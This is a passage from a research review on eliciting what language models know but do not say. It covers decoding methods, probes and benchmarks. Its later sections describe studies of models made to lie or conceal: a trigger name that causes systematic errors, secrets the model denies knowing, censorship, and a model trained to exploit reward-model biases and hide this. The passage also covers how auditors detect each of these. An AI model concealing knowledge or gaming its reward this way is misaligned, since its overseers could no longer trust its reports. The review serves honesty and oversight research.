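The criticism about sampling does not apply to the main text results. Chuang and colleagues used greedy decoding for TruthfulQA, StrategyQA and GSM8K, and the multiple-choice tests involve no sampling. O'Brien and Lewis also compared their method with greedy decoding. In a separate experiment, they took a majority vote over many sampled solutions and found that the full contrast improved results but the cutoff alone did not.

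The criticism about a one-sided push is harder to dismiss, because TruthfulQA is itself one-sided. Lin and colleagues wrote its questions to have a tempting wrong answer. For 437 of the 817, they also tested candidate questions on GPT-3 and dropped those it consistently answered correctly. A method that penalises the obvious answer will therefore tend to score well on TruthfulQA whether or not it has any access to the facts. The smaller gains on FACTOR and the losses on TriviaQA, where the obvious answer is more often right, are consistent with this. Lin and colleagues' trivia versions of the same questions would make a good control, because a decoding method that draws on the model's knowledge should not make those answers worse.

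A side experiment by Chuang and colleagues serves as a partial control of the kind Bendre and colleagues used. It always contrasts the last layer with layer 0, where the network has not yet combined the latest token with the rest of the context, so the layer-0 readout cannot contain a misconception about the particular question. This version still raised MC2 for LLaMA-7B from 40.6% to 61.7%, compared with 63.8% for DoLa, and came within three points of DoLa at the other model sizes.

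Most of the MC2 gain therefore does not require the process in the Seattle and Olympia example, where an early layer favours the popular answer and later layers add the fact. The contrast with layer 0 might still be useful because it favours tokens that the question makes likely over tokens that tend to follow the previous word in any text, but this would be a general correction to the model's style of prediction. In the 2026 study, DoLa mostly picked the shallowest layer it was allowed to use in LLaMA-7B, so it may adapt to each token less than its design suggests.

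The image studies subtract something different from what DoLa subtracts, so the same failures may not occur in text. They do show that a contrastive method can improve a benchmark score without using information that a probe can read from the same network. A text study could check for this by testing whether the contrast affects wrong answers differently from right ones, and by comparing it with a constant or with noise.

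### Correct answers that people already know

If a decoding method passed all these checks and made a model truthful on every question in TruthfulQA, the model would avoid popular misconceptions, but it could do so by predicting what a well-informed person would write, as with the capital of Australia. Each question comes with a source that supports the true answer, such as a Wikipedia page, and the person who scored 94% had internet access and a suggested two minutes per question. A language model's training text contains both the superstition about mirrors and the writing of people who reject it. A model that imitates the people who reject it is more useful than one that imitates believers, but it is still simulating people.

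Chuang and colleagues acknowledge a related limit. DoLa relies on what the model learned in training, so it cannot correct misinformation learned there. It can favour August 2 over July 4 presumably because some of the training text had the right date. If every writer had made the same mistake, and the model had no other evidence, contrasting layers could not produce the correct date. The more interesting case for elicitation is when all the writers are wrong but the model has worked out the truth from other evidence. TruthfulQA and FACTOR contain no such cases, because their designers could only mark an answer as true if they knew it was true.

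Lin and colleagues note that a good score on their benchmark does not imply truthfulness in a specialised field, but a poor score does indicate a weakness. Failure is also more informative than success when testing elicitation. If a model repeats the superstition about mirrors after someone applies a decoding method, it either does not know the truth or is still failing to report it. A right answer could come from a reporter that states what the model knows or from one that states what a human would believe.

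## Measurements of knowledge that outputs do not show

A benchmark score shows how often a model answers correctly, but not how many of its wrong answers concern facts that it holds. Several research groups have tried to measure this by looking for signs that a model holds a fact, then checking whether the fact appears in its ordinary answers. Each group uses a different test for whether a model holds a fact, and the results depend on the test.

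### Ranking answers from outside and inside a model

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, define a model's knowledge of a fact by how well it ranks possible answers. For each question they collect plausible answers, pair every correct answer with every incorrect one, and compute

$$K = \frac{\text{pairs in which the correct answer scores higher}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

The model has full knowledge of the fact when $K$ is 1, which requires every correct answer to outrank every wrong one. The correct answers can include several wordings, such as "NYC" and "New York City".

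The value of $K$ depends on where the scores come from. An external score uses only the model's token probabilities. Gekhman and colleagues tested three: the probability of the whole answer, that probability adjusted for length, and P(True), the probability the model assigns to an answer being correct when prompted to check it. Their internal score comes from a probe applied to the model's hidden state after it has processed the question and a candidate answer. By their definition, a model has hidden knowledge if the internal score ranks answers better than any external score does.

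One of the paper's examples is the question "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The B58 is a Volvo bus, but BMW also makes an engine called the B58. The table shows some of the scores from Gemma-2-9B.

| Answer | Correct | Probability of the answer | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | no | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
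| BMW engines | no | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | no | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | no | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |

Pairing each of the two correct answers with each of the four incorrect ones gives eight pairs. The answer probabilities put three pairs in the right order, so $K$ is 0.375. P(True) gets five right, and the probe gets all eight. However, the probe's highest score, for "Volvo Buses", is only 0.465, so a threshold of 0.5 would reject all six answers. $K$ measures only the order of the answers, so a perfect $K$ does not show that the model marks any of them as true.

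The full study used about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. For each question, Gekhman and colleagues sampled 1,000 answers at temperature 1, and another language model compared them with the answer in Wikidata, a public database of facts. If the samples did not include the Wikidata answer, the researchers added it. In all three main models, the probe beat the best external score on all four kinds of question. The relative gap averaged 40%, equivalent to ordering 70% of pairs correctly instead of 50%. It was 14% for Llama-3-8B, 48% for Mistral-7B and 57% for Gemma-2-9B. In a smaller test of Qwen3-32B, it was 12.5%.

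P(True) was the best external score in every case, and it needs no access to hidden states. Asking the model to check an answer therefore reveals some knowledge that it does not show when it writes one. The definition of hidden knowledge covers every possible external score, but the study tried only three, so a better prompt might further narrow the gap between internal and external scores. A better internal score might widen the gap, which is why Gekhman and colleagues describe their results as a lower bound.

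### Correct answers that never appear

For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. When the researchers added the correct answer to these samples by hand, the probe ranked it above every wrong one for 9% of all questions. Counting only cases where the model also gave the correct answer a probability below 1% lowers the figure to 7.2%.

If an answer does not appear in 1,000 samples, the model may still be able to produce it. An answer with a probability of 0.001 has a 37% chance of not appearing in that many samples. But Gekhman and colleagues point out that many popular decoding methods also have difficulty producing such answers, because these methods rely on the same token probabilities. In the Volvo example, "BMW" has a probability of 0.761. Contrastive decoding usually excludes tokens below a tenth of the highest token probability, here about 0.076, so it would probably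 discard "Volvo" before making any comparison.

Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi (2026), in *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition*, use "latent knowledge" for facts that are easier to reach, counting a fact as latent if at least one of 50 sampled answers is correct. They tested Llama-3.1-8B on the identifiers of medical terms and then trained it on them. It learned the latent facts after an average of 2.9 passes through the training data, compared with 11.4 for the others. Their test would miss the answers in *Inside-Out* that sampling never produced.

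The model scores other words higher than those missing answers, so decoding could help if it had the information that the probe uses. The probe's scores stop improving around layer 11 or 12 of 32 and drop only slightly in the last few layers, so most of the information is still present near the end of the network.

But the probe reads a hidden state that the model computes after processing a candidate answer. That state does not yet exist when the model is about to write its first word. DoLa and SLED have to use the hidden states available at that point, which may contain much less information about whether "Volvo Buses" is right. *Inside-Out* mainly shows that models recognise some answers that they don't produce.

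### Using a probe to choose an answer

If a model recognises answers better than it produces them, a natural remedy is to sample many answers and let a probe choose among them. Orgad and colleagues did this with 30 samples per question in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, and Gekhman and colleagues later used 1,000. The table gives the percentage of questions answered correctly with each method.

| Choice of answer | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B | Gemma-2-9B | Average |
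|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 22.1 | 18.8 | 22.7 | 21.2 |
| Most common sample | 23.7 | 19.7 | 22.6 | 22.0 |
| Most probable sample | 23.6 | 20.0 | 23.2 | 22.3 |
| Highest probe score | 25.4 | 22.0 | 23.7 | 23.7 |
| Highest probe score, correct answer added | 34.5 | 33.9 | 27.6 | 32.0 |
| Perfect choice among the samples | 44.2 | 38.9 | 49.8 | 44.3 |

The probe raised average accuracy by 2.5 percentage points, a relative gain of 12%. Choosing the most probable sample achieved nearly half of that gain without a probe. Adding the correct answer to the candidates raised accuracy much further, to 32.0%, but this requires already knowing the answer.

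Gemma had the largest gap in $K$ but gained 1.0 point, while Llama had the smallest gap of the three models and gained 3.3. One reason is that $K$ depends on how highly a model ranks every wording of the right answer, whereas selection needs only one correct answer at the top. Suppose a question has two correct and three incorrect candidates. A model that ranks one correct answer first and the other last orders three of the six correct-incorrect pairs correctly, and selection succeeds. If it instead ranks an incorrect answer first and both correct ones next, it orders four pairs correctly, but selection fails. The 40% gap is therefore not an estimate of how much more accurate the models could become.

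### Facts that surface only in some contexts

*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) compares the facts that models store with the facts they can recall. The method does not require reading hidden states, so the paper could include commercial models whose weights are not public. It tests 13 models on a new benchmark of 2,150 facts from Wikipedia.

By the paper's definition, a model *encodes* a fact if it can reproduce the fact in its original context. The model sees the Wikipedia text up to the missing words, typically about 100 words, and must pass either of two tasks: continuing the sentence or answering a question at the end of the passage. A model *knows* a fact only if it also passes four questions without the passage. Two ask in the direction of the original text, such as where Oasis played its first gig, and two ask in reverse, such as which band played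 its first gig at the Boardwalk club. The model gets eight attempts at each task and passes if more than half of its gradable responses are correct.

The strongest models in the study, including GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro, encoded 95 to 98% of the facts but failed to recall 26 to 34% directly. In the Gemma 3 family, increasing the size from 1 billion to 27 billion weights cut encoding failures from 85% to 23% of facts. A growing share of the remaining errors concerned facts that the models had encoded.

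The definitions create part of this gap. A model with an independent 90% chance of passing each task would pass at least one of the two encoding tasks for 99% of facts, but all four knowledge questions for only 66%.

The models' failures to recall encoded facts varied systematically with page views and the direction of the question. Gemini-3-Pro encoded 94.5% of facts from the least-viewed fifth of the Wikipedia pages and 99.5% of those from the most-viewed fifth. Of the facts it encoded, it directly recalled 63.3% from the least-viewed pages and 84.6% from the most-viewed. GPT-5 directly recalled 82.9% of encoded facts when the question followed the direction of the text and 74% when it was reversed. In multiple-choice form, the reversed questions were no harder for any of the 13 models.

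As in *Inside-Out*, the models recognised answers that they failed to produce. Calderon and colleagues suggest that such knowledge may only seem inaccessible, and that the right prompt or context could elicit it. If so, some of the gap that a probe detects is due to poorly chosen questions. Their experiments make this plausible, but they did not test it on the questions from *Inside-Out*.

### Longer reasoning and token reweighting

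Calderon and colleagues also let the models think by writing intermediate text before answering. In models designed to do this, such as GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro, thinking recovered 40 to 65% of the facts that the model encoded but did not directly know, and at most 20% of the facts it did not encode. These figures exclude GPT-4.1 and Gemma 3, which the researchers prompted to reason step by step.

Thinking helped most where direct recall was weakest. It raised Gemini-3-Pro's recall of encoded facts by 20.1 points for the least-viewed pages and 11.3 for the most-viewed. In the models designed for thinking, correct answers became more consistent across attempts, which counts against the explanation that thinking helps by producing more varied answers, and so more chances of a correct one. Calderon and colleagues conclude that thinking mainly helps a model find a stored fact, since the questions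 do not require a chain of deductions. They acknowledge that inference from related facts would also partly explain the results, because a model that does not encode a fact may also lack the related ones.

Token reweighting works with the scores and hidden states that the model has computed from the current context. If none of these favours "Oasis", contrasting them will not help. Thinking instead adds text to the context, from which the model computes new hidden states. A model that first writes about bands from Manchester might then give "Oasis" the highest score, so that even greedy decoding would choose it.

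O'Brien and Lewis's results fit this account, since contrastive decoding gave no consistent benefit when the model answered without written reasoning.

Calderon and colleagues did not compare thinking with contrastive methods, so their results do not show which would recover more facts. Such a comparison would also be uneven, because models designed for thinking have had extra training, while contrastive decoding is applied to a finished model. Still, if a model recalls a fact only in certain contexts, adding useful context addresses the problem more directly than adjusting the scores produced from an unhelpful context. Even with thinking, the strongest models failed to recall 11 to 12% of the facts.

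### Restricting answers to a list

*Retrieval-Constrained Decoding Reveals Underestimated Parametric Knowledge in Language Models* (El Hamdani, Haffoudhi and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger gain from decoding. Its method arranges the tokens of a list of permitted names as a branching tree. At each step, the model can generate only a token that continues one of the names, ends the answer, or starts another name.

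On 19,137 questions based on YAGO, a curated subset of Wikidata, the method raised Llama-3.1-70B's F1 score from 32.3% with ordinary decoding to 46.0%. F1 combines the share of the model's answers that are correct with the share of the correct answers that it gives. Llama-3.1-8B's score rose from 20.8% to 33.0%, slightly above the larger model's score with ordinary decoding.

The permitted names come from the database, not from the model. For a question about a building's material, the method retrieves every material that the database lists for anything, so the list always includes the right answer and leaves out many wrong ones. El Hamdani and colleagues measured the effect of this selection by using a single list of about 3.6 million names for every question. Llama-3.1-70B then scored 35.8%, so about 10 of its 13.7 points of improvement depended on a list suited to the question. Llama-3.1-8B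 scored 29.1% with the single list and kept about two-thirds of its gain.

Some of the improvement is only a change of wording, because an answer had to match the database's name exactly. When asked what the Washington Square Arch is made from, the model answered "marble" under ordinary decoding, which did not match "Tuckahoe marble". With the list, it gave the full name. In other cases, the content changed. Ordinary decoding gave Punjabi as the language of the television series *Choti Sarrdaarni*, while the constrained version gave the correct answer, Hindi. The F1 score counts both kinds of change equally as improvements.

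Another test put the list in the prompt and left decoding unchanged. Llama-3.1-8B scored 32.5%, almost the same as with constrained decoding, which suggests that the list itself accounts for most of that model's gain. Smaller models made less use of the list in the prompt. SmolLM2-1.7B, for example, scored 4.3% with this method and 14.6% with constrained decoding.

These results show that strict scoring of free-form answers can underestimate what a model knows. They help little with the SmartVault, where questions about the diamond allow only "yes" or "no" and the model can already produce both answers.

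### What probes detect

The evidence from *Inside-Out* depends on a trained probe, which could have learned facts from its training data instead of extracting them from the model. Gekhman and colleagues trained the probe on 2,000 questions, each with one correct and one incorrect answer, and kept the subjects and answers separate from those in the test. They also trained classifiers on the words alone, and on the model's token vectors before any layer had processed them. These classifiers classified 49 to 51% of test answers correctly, compared with 50% for guessing and 64% for the probe.

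This makes it unlikely that the probe had memorised useful facts. It could still have learned another property that tends to accompany correct answers. Its incorrect training examples were sampled at a temperature of 2, which can produce strange answers, so the probe might partly detect whether a name looks plausible. The labels also determine which pattern in the hidden states the probe uses to classify answers as correct, and the model may not use that pattern when it writes an answer.

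*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) argues that hidden states mainly show whether a model is recalling something about the subject, regardless of whether the answer is true. For example, Barack Obama's name often appears near "Chicago" in training text, which can help a model say correctly that he studied there but can also lead it to say wrongly that he was born there.

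Cheang and colleagues identified errors of this kind by blocking the flow of information from the subject's name and measuring how much the model's predictions changed. They classified an error as associated if the predictions changed more than the average for correct answers. Other errors were unassociated, such as a guess about the birthplace of a person the model has no information about. The table shows how well different signals separated each kind of error from correct answers in LLaMA-3-8B. Each figure is the probability that a signal ranks a random correct answer above a random error, so 0.5 is chance.

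| Signal | Associated errors | Unassociated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the subject's hidden states | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Probe on attention to the subject | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Probe on the last token's hidden state | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Probability of the answer's tokens | 0.49 | 0.86 |

Detection worked well when the model was guessing but poorly when a learned association had misled it. Errors caused by learned associations made up 14% of answers about the most popular group of subjects and 1% about the least popular. These errors resemble the popular misconceptions in TruthfulQA, and a probe that mostly detects guessing would do little to catch either.

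The study weakens the claim that hidden states contain a general marker of truth, but it doesn't refute the claim that they contain more information than the output. Even for associated errors, the best probe reached 0.69 while the answer's probability was at chance. Cheang and colleagues compared answers to different questions, whereas *Inside-Out* ranks answers to the same question. A signal that showed only whether the model knew something about Obama would be similar for "Honolulu" and "Chicago", so it could not rank them. But the strength of each city's association with Obama could rank them, and it would often favour the right answer without representing truth.

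In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) also question whether a model's representations still separate true statements from false ones when the statements are presented differently. They altered statements by adding typos or punctuation, translating them, or rearranging the words to imitate Yoda from *Star Wars*. They then trained and tested new probes on the altered statements, so that a poor result would reflect the model's representations and not just a probe fitted to ordinary text.

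Probes on Llama 3.1 8B separated true from false almost perfectly on simple statements in their original form, scoring at least 0.96 on the table's scale. Their performance fell as the altered statements became less probable under the model. On a set of exam questions, it fell about as steeply for questions the model normally answered correctly as for the whole set. The same pattern appeared across ten models from four families, although some were much more robust than others.

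P(True) also declined, and on the simple statements it declined faster than the probes did. The outputs are therefore brittle too, and the gap between hidden states and outputs could remain under these alterations. The results do challenge the idea that a model stores a fact in one stable form that any suitable method can read.

Haller and colleagues acknowledge that some of their alterations are unlikely in normal use. Calderon and colleagues found no significant effect from natural rephrasing in their 13 models, so the brittleness may matter mainly for unusual text. But a hidden theft might produce an input unlike anything in the probe's training data.

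### Questions with known answers

Like TruthfulQA and FACTOR, all of these studies use facts that people already know. *Inside-Out* takes its correct answers from Wikidata, *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* takes them from Wikipedia, and Retrieval-Constrained Decoding takes its list of possible answers from a database. To compute $K$ for a question, researchers must first sort the candidate answers into correct and incorrect, and they need a reference to check a model's response against before they can confirm that the model encodes a fact.

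The measurements therefore show that models often fail to state public facts that they can recognise or recall in another context. Unlike the models in some other experiments, these had not been trained to conceal the facts. The measurements don't show whether the models also hold facts that nobody has written down, or what a successful probe detects. On questions about authors and manufacturers, a probe that had learned to predict what a well-informed person would say would score as well as one that detected truth.

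## Experiments on models made to answer falsely

When a model names the wrong manufacturer of a bus, researchers cannot be certain that it holds the right answer. Some experiments reduce this doubt by taking a model that can answer correctly and making it answer falsely, through misleading examples in the prompt or extra training. The researchers know both the true answer and the false one, so they can check which a technique recovers. These experiments resemble the choice between a direct translator and a human simulator more closely than a benchmark of public facts does.

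### Copying wrong labels

Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023), in *Overthinking the Truth*, used only the prompt to make models answer wrongly. Each prompt contained up to 40 solved examples of a classification task, such as judging whether a film review is positive or negative, followed by a new item. All the examples had correct labels in one version, while in another the researchers swapped the labels consistently, labelling every positive review "negative" and vice versa. They tested 11 models on 14 datasets.

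The swapped labels lowered accuracy, and more examples generally lowered it further. On tasks with more than two labels, the researchers could check whether the models were copying the errors or were just confused. GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion weights, was copying them, since it chose the swapped label about twice as often after 40 examples as it did without any.

Halawi and colleagues then took an early-exit readout from every layer. In the early layers, accuracy was similar with correct and swapped labels. After a certain depth, it tended to rise with correct labels and fall with swapped ones. In GPT-J the two diverged between layers 13 and 14 on all but two datasets. The table gives the average accuracy of three models, with and without their late layers (those after layer 16 in GPT-J, 30 in GPT2-XL and 32 in GPT-NeoX).

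| Model | Swapped labels, all layers | Swapped labels, late layers removed | Correct labels, all layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 37.4 | 47.7 | 65.5 |
| GPT2-XL | 42.0 | 44.6 | 54.2 |
| GPT-NeoX | 45.2 | 46.1 | 61.7 |

For GPT-J, reading an earlier layer recovered 10.3 points of the 28.1-point gap between swapped and correct labels, or a little over a third. It recovered about a fifth of the gap for GPT2-XL and about a twentieth for GPT-NeoX, where the gain was smaller than the standard error of 1.5 points. Halawi and colleagues report that early readouts also beat the last layer in the other models, including Llama-2-7B, where layer 19 did better on all 14 datasets.

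The researchers calculated these percentages from the probabilities the models gave to each label, not from text the models wrote. For a task with two labels, they counted an answer as right if the correct label's probability was above its median for the whole dataset. This calibration makes the results less sensitive to the wording of the prompt, but it needs a large batch of similar questions with a known balance of answers, and the owner of the SmartVault would have neither.

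The researchers traced much of the copying to attention heads, the components of each layer that bring in information from earlier tokens. Switching off only the late attention heads raised GPT-J's accuracy to 47.6%, almost as much as removing the late layers entirely. They then used a toy task of sorting words into plants, sports and animals to find heads that attend to the labels of earlier examples similar to the new item. Switching off the five heads that did this most strongly narrowed the accuracy gap between correct and swapped labels by an average of 38.9% on the 14 real datasets, while switching off five random heads barely narrowed it. Removing the five strongest heads reduced accuracy only slightly when the labels were correct.

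Halawi and colleagues tested whether a model shown 40 reversed labels has simply understood that the task reverses them, in which case its answer follows the task and is not false. They replaced "positive" and "negative" with "A" and "B" in a sentiment task. If the model had only learned an arbitrary code, the change should not have mattered. Readouts from early layers beat chance with the meaningful labels but not with the letters. The early layers therefore seem to use the ordinary meaning of the labels, before later layers adopt the pattern in the prompt.

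### Which direction to contrast

DoLa favours tokens whose probability rises between an early layer and the last. It needs an early layer whose prediction is, in Chuang and colleagues' words, "plausible but less factual". With swapped labels, the early layer's prediction is the more factual one, so DoLa would tend to strengthen the error.

The table below uses invented probabilities to compare the earlier example about Washington State with a positive film review that follows reversed examples. For the review, "negative" has a probability of 0.40 in the early layer and 0.65 in the last layer. The reversed contrast divides the early-layer probability by the last-layer probability.

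| True answer | Early layer | Final layer | After DoLa | After the reversed contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olympia | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.83 | 0.17 |
| Positive | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.26 | 0.74 |

DoLa corrects the answer about the capital but makes the error about the review worse, and reversing the contrast does the opposite. DoLa's rule for selecting a layer cannot determine which direction to use, because the Jensen-Shannon divergence between two layers is the same in either order. For the review, the rule may select the layer with the right answer because that layer disagrees most with the last one, and DoLa would then subtract that layer's output.

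The two sets of experiments are compatible, because upper layers could add facts when a question calls for them and also copy errors when the prompt contains many. Whether a decoding method should move toward or away from the last layer's answer then depends on why that layer changed it. Halawi and colleagues knew the reason because they had put the wrong labels in the prompts themselves.

A developer could choose the direction the way DoLa's designers chose a range of layers, by testing the options on questions with known answers. But if those questions resemble the one about Washington State, the test will favour DoLa's direction and won't cover cases where later layers replace the truth with something else. To choose a direction, the owner of the vault would need to know whether a hidden theft is more like a forgotten fact or a copied error.

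Switching off the copying heads avoids some of this difficulty. It does little harm when the examples are correct, so nobody has to decide in advance whether a prompt is misleading. However, it goes beyond decoding because it changes the network's computation, and it addresses only falsehoods that the model copies from its context. Finding the heads also required a task on which the researchers could label the errors.

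### Quirky language models

In work first released in 2023, Mallen, Belrose and their colleagues trained "quirky" language models to make systematic errors when the name "Bob" appears in the prompt and to answer truthfully otherwise. The errors come from the models' weights, not from wrong labels that a reader could see in the prompt. Probes could usually recover the correct answer from the hidden states even when the output was wrong.

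The results are shares of a gap. Let $A$ be the probability that a score ranks a random true statement above a random false one. The share that a probe recovers is

$$R = \frac{A_{\text{probe, untruthful}} - A_{\text{output, untruthful}}}{A_{\text{output, truthful}} - A_{\text{output, untruthful}}}$$

where "truthful" and "untruthful" refer to the prompt's context. The best probe recovered 89% of the gap overall, and 75% on questions harder than those used to train it. It was a logistic regression, a simple classifier trained on labelled examples, and it compared the hidden states that the model produced for opposite answers to the same question.

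Output probabilities from the untruthful context recover 0% of the gap by definition. If the outputs score 0.95 in truthful contexts and 0.35 in untruthful ones, a probe that recovered 89% of the gap would score about 0.88, and one that recovered 75% would score 0.80. Someone who knew that the name "Bob" signals errors could reverse the outputs' ranking and score 0.65 without a probe, but the same reversal would score 0.05 in the truthful context. As with layers, using the outputs well requires knowing which context applies.

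These results are some of the best evidence for optimism about probes. In truthful contexts, the correct answer is also the answer the model is about to give, so a probe trained there could learn to detect either. A probe that had learned to predict the model's output would fail when "Bob" appeared. The probes that transferred well had mostly learned something closer to the truth, although the training labels did not require it. The test on harder questions also follows the training plan for the SmartVault's reporter.

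In another test, the researchers looked for unusual activity inside the network, without asking what the correct answer was. This approach separated untruthful from truthful behaviour with a score of 0.95 on the same scale as $A$. Such an alarm would help the vault's owner even without an explanation. But the name in the prompt accompanied the untruthful behaviour, so the detector may have responded partly to the name. A real theft would not come with such a consistent marker.

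### Secrets that models deny knowing

Cywiński and colleagues trained three kinds of model to use a piece of information while refusing to state it. Some tailor their replies to the user's gender, some give hints about a secret word, and one follows an encoded instruction in the prompt. To compare elicitation techniques, they gave the results of each to a smaller language model, the auditor, which had to guess the secret.

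The table gives the auditor's scores when the prompts demanded the secret directly. For the word and the gender, the score is the percentage of correct guesses. Guessing the gender at random would give 50. For the instruction, the score is a rating from 0 to 100 of how closely the best of five guesses matched it.

| Information given to the auditor | Secret word | Encoded instruction | User's gender |
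|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt and ordinary reply | 1 | 13 | 50 |
| Reply sampled at high temperature | 2 | 23 | 60 |
| Early-exit readout | 4 | 21 | 66 |
| Best technique using hidden states | 4 | 52 | 87 |
| Best technique using only outputs | 7 | 97 | 98 |

The best output-based technique worked by changing the model's conversational context. High-temperature sampling was the only technique that changed decoding alone, and it helped about as much as the early-exit readout on two of the three secrets. Cywiński and colleagues attribute its small gains mainly to less coherent text that sometimes contained a clue, such as an emoji associated with one gender.

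Early-exit readouts worked much better when the model was using its secret. When users asked for an ordinary hint, giving the auditor a readout raised its success on the secret word from 42% to 84%. Readouts from the same model before the secret training lowered success to 19%, so the useful information came from that training. On ordinary requests, though, the readout slightly lowered the score for the encoded instruction, from 24 to 19.

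Cywiński and colleagues explain the difference by noting that a model can refuse a direct question without using the secret. The hidden states that DoLa and SLED use may therefore not contain the secret when the model is about to refuse. A new context can make the model compute it, as thinking did for some facts in Calderon and colleagues' experiments.

The secrets also affected what the models wrote elsewhere, so the argument about models with identical outputs does not apply to these models. A model whose secret affected none of its outputs would be harder to test, and the success of output-based techniques here is little evidence about that case.

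Brief training can also make a secret unrealistically easy to find. In an earlier version of the experiment, the researchers trained the secret-word and gender models without unrelated conversations. The hidden states became biased towards the secret, and techniques that read them looked far too effective on the secret word. For the final version, they mixed in ten times as many unrelated examples as examples that introduced the secret. They caution that secrets which emerge from longer and more varied training may be harder to extract.

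### Falsehoods that the researchers did not plant

Censored models let researchers test elicitation methods without building a model for the purpose. Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, studied open-weight models whose Chinese developers had trained them to avoid politically sensitive subjects, such as the Tiananmen Square protests of 1989. Two Qwen3 models often refused questions on these subjects or stated falsehoods, but occasionally gave correct answers, which suggests that they had learned the relevant facts.

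The test used 90 questions, along with more than 1,500 facts from GPT-4.1-mini, an uncensored model of similar ability. The researchers kept a fact only if it appeared in at least three of 20 replies and passed a check by another model. The censored models became more truthful most reliably when the researchers changed the form of the prompt, added examples of truthful answers or trained the models on general honesty. The strongest of these methods also worked on larger models, including DeepSeek-R1, but none removed all the false answers.

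Letting the models reason before answering did not significantly change their honesty. Reasoning helped models find ordinary facts, but it may do little to make them reveal facts they were trained to withhold.

Casademunt and colleagues also asked a censored model to classify its own replies as true or false, and it did almost as well as an uncensored one. This suggests a simple decoding procedure, which is to sample several replies and keep one that the model classifies as true. It needs no access to hidden states, but it works only if at least one of the samples is true and the model judges them honestly.

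The choice of questions makes true answers easier to recover. Casademunt and colleagues preferred questions that the models sometimes answered truthfully and sometimes lied about over questions that the models always refused. They expected that removing the models' tendency to refuse would largely solve the refused questions. The benchmark therefore contains few truths that ordinary sampling never reaches, although such truths would be the hardest test of an elicitation method.

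### Training a second persona to review answers

Asking a model to judge its own answers fails if developers also train the model against this. Anthropic researchers built such a model from Llama 3.3 70B as a test for auditors. They trained it to exploit invented biases in a system that scores its answers, such as higher scores for answers that mention countries' populations, and never to disclose this. Asking a replica of the model to review its own answers exposed none of the exploitation.

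In *Split Personality Training*, Dietz, Wale and colleagues (2026) gave this model a second persona, stored in a small set of added weights. These are off while the model answers, then switched on so that the persona can review the answer. The training examples came from other tasks and contained none of the invented biases. Another language model wrote the target reviews. It was shown the model's behaviour under both a neutral and a misleading instruction, which an ordinary reader would not have seen. For the vault, Christiano and colleagues proposed similar labels from a secret tamperer.

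| Reviewer | Exploiting answers detected | Clean answers passed | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 0.0% | 100.0% | 50.0% |
| Ordinary Llama 3.3 | 46.1% | 98.3% | 72.2% |
| The model with its second persona | 96.6% | 95.3% | 96.0% |

An ordinary model with no knowledge of the biases could detect nearly half of the exploiting answers. The rise from 72.2% to 96.0% is therefore a better measure of the value of inside knowledge than the rise from 50%, but even this comparison is uneven, because ordinary Llama had no training as a reviewer. The written reviews are more persuasive evidence of inside knowledge, because they often named the particular bias that an answer exploited, and an outside reader could not have known about a bias invented for the test.

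The best version's added weights are active while the model rereads the conversation, so the hidden states it reads differ from those the model had when it wrote the answer. In versions that left these states unchanged, average accuracy fell to between 84.8% and 87.3%. Dietz and colleagues trained each version once and reported the best of two to four review instructions, so small differences between versions mean little. The method is a form of training, so its success does not show that a decoding rule could obtain the same information from the original weights.

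*MechELK* (Park, Choi and colleagues, 2026) also claims to bring out hidden answers, with an average accuracy of 84.7%, but its method uses the correct answer to each question. The method compares the network's activity for the correct answer with its activity for wrong ones, then strengthens the features that make the correct answer more probable. A high score is not evidence of elicitation, because the researchers have supplied the answer they claim to recover. The reported average also does not match the paper's main results table, where the method's six scores average 83.4%.

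### How a planted falsehood differs from a human simulator

Despite these weaknesses, the experiments give considerable reason for optimism. When a model was made to say something false, the truth could often still be recovered through an earlier layer, a probe, a new context or a modest amount of extra training. Split Personality Training recovered knowledge even from a model that had learned to deny it. These results are hard to reconcile with the pessimistic view that a misleading reporter leaves nothing to find.

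These experiments give less reason for optimism about decoding than about other methods. Probes, altered contexts and new weights produced the strongest results, while high temperatures and early-exit readouts did worse wherever the researchers compared them. Halawi and colleagues' readouts, which came closest to a decoding method, recovered at most about a third of the lost accuracy in the three models with published averages.

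In most of these experiments, the model also learned the truth, or how to work it out, before it learned the falsehood. Pretraining taught it about films or arithmetic, and a prompt or a short round of training then changed its answers. The secret-word models, for example, were trained on 150 examples of hiding the word. A small change like this may leave the earlier computation almost intact and alter only the final steps. The vault's reporter, by contrast, could learn to imitate people from the start, leaving no earlier honest version to return to. Censored models are more realistic because their developers trained them for ordinary use, but they too probably learned the facts in pretraining, before they were censored.

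The truths were also easy to put into words, so no technique had to translate an unfamiliar concept into human terms. A review is positive or negative, a user is male or female, and a secret word is a single word. Even the invented scoring biases could each be described in a sentence.

The researchers used known answers both to score the techniques and to tune them. Casademunt and colleagues used ten separate questions to choose the best version of each technique, and Cywiński and colleagues used a validation set to choose layers and other settings. As with DoLa's layer ranges, those settings might not suit questions whose answers nobody can check.

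Finally, a careful person would not have believed the planted falsehoods. Nobody looking at the evidence would make Bob's errors, and an informed reader would label the film reviews correctly. As with public facts, a probe or context that only elicited a well-informed person's views would therefore have passed most of these tests.

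## What decoding experiments imply for superhuman systems

The elicitation problem matters most for systems that know more than anyone who could check them. There is good evidence that decoding can raise a model's performance above that of the people it learned from, but this doesn't imply that the model's reports become honest.

### A chess model stronger than its teachers

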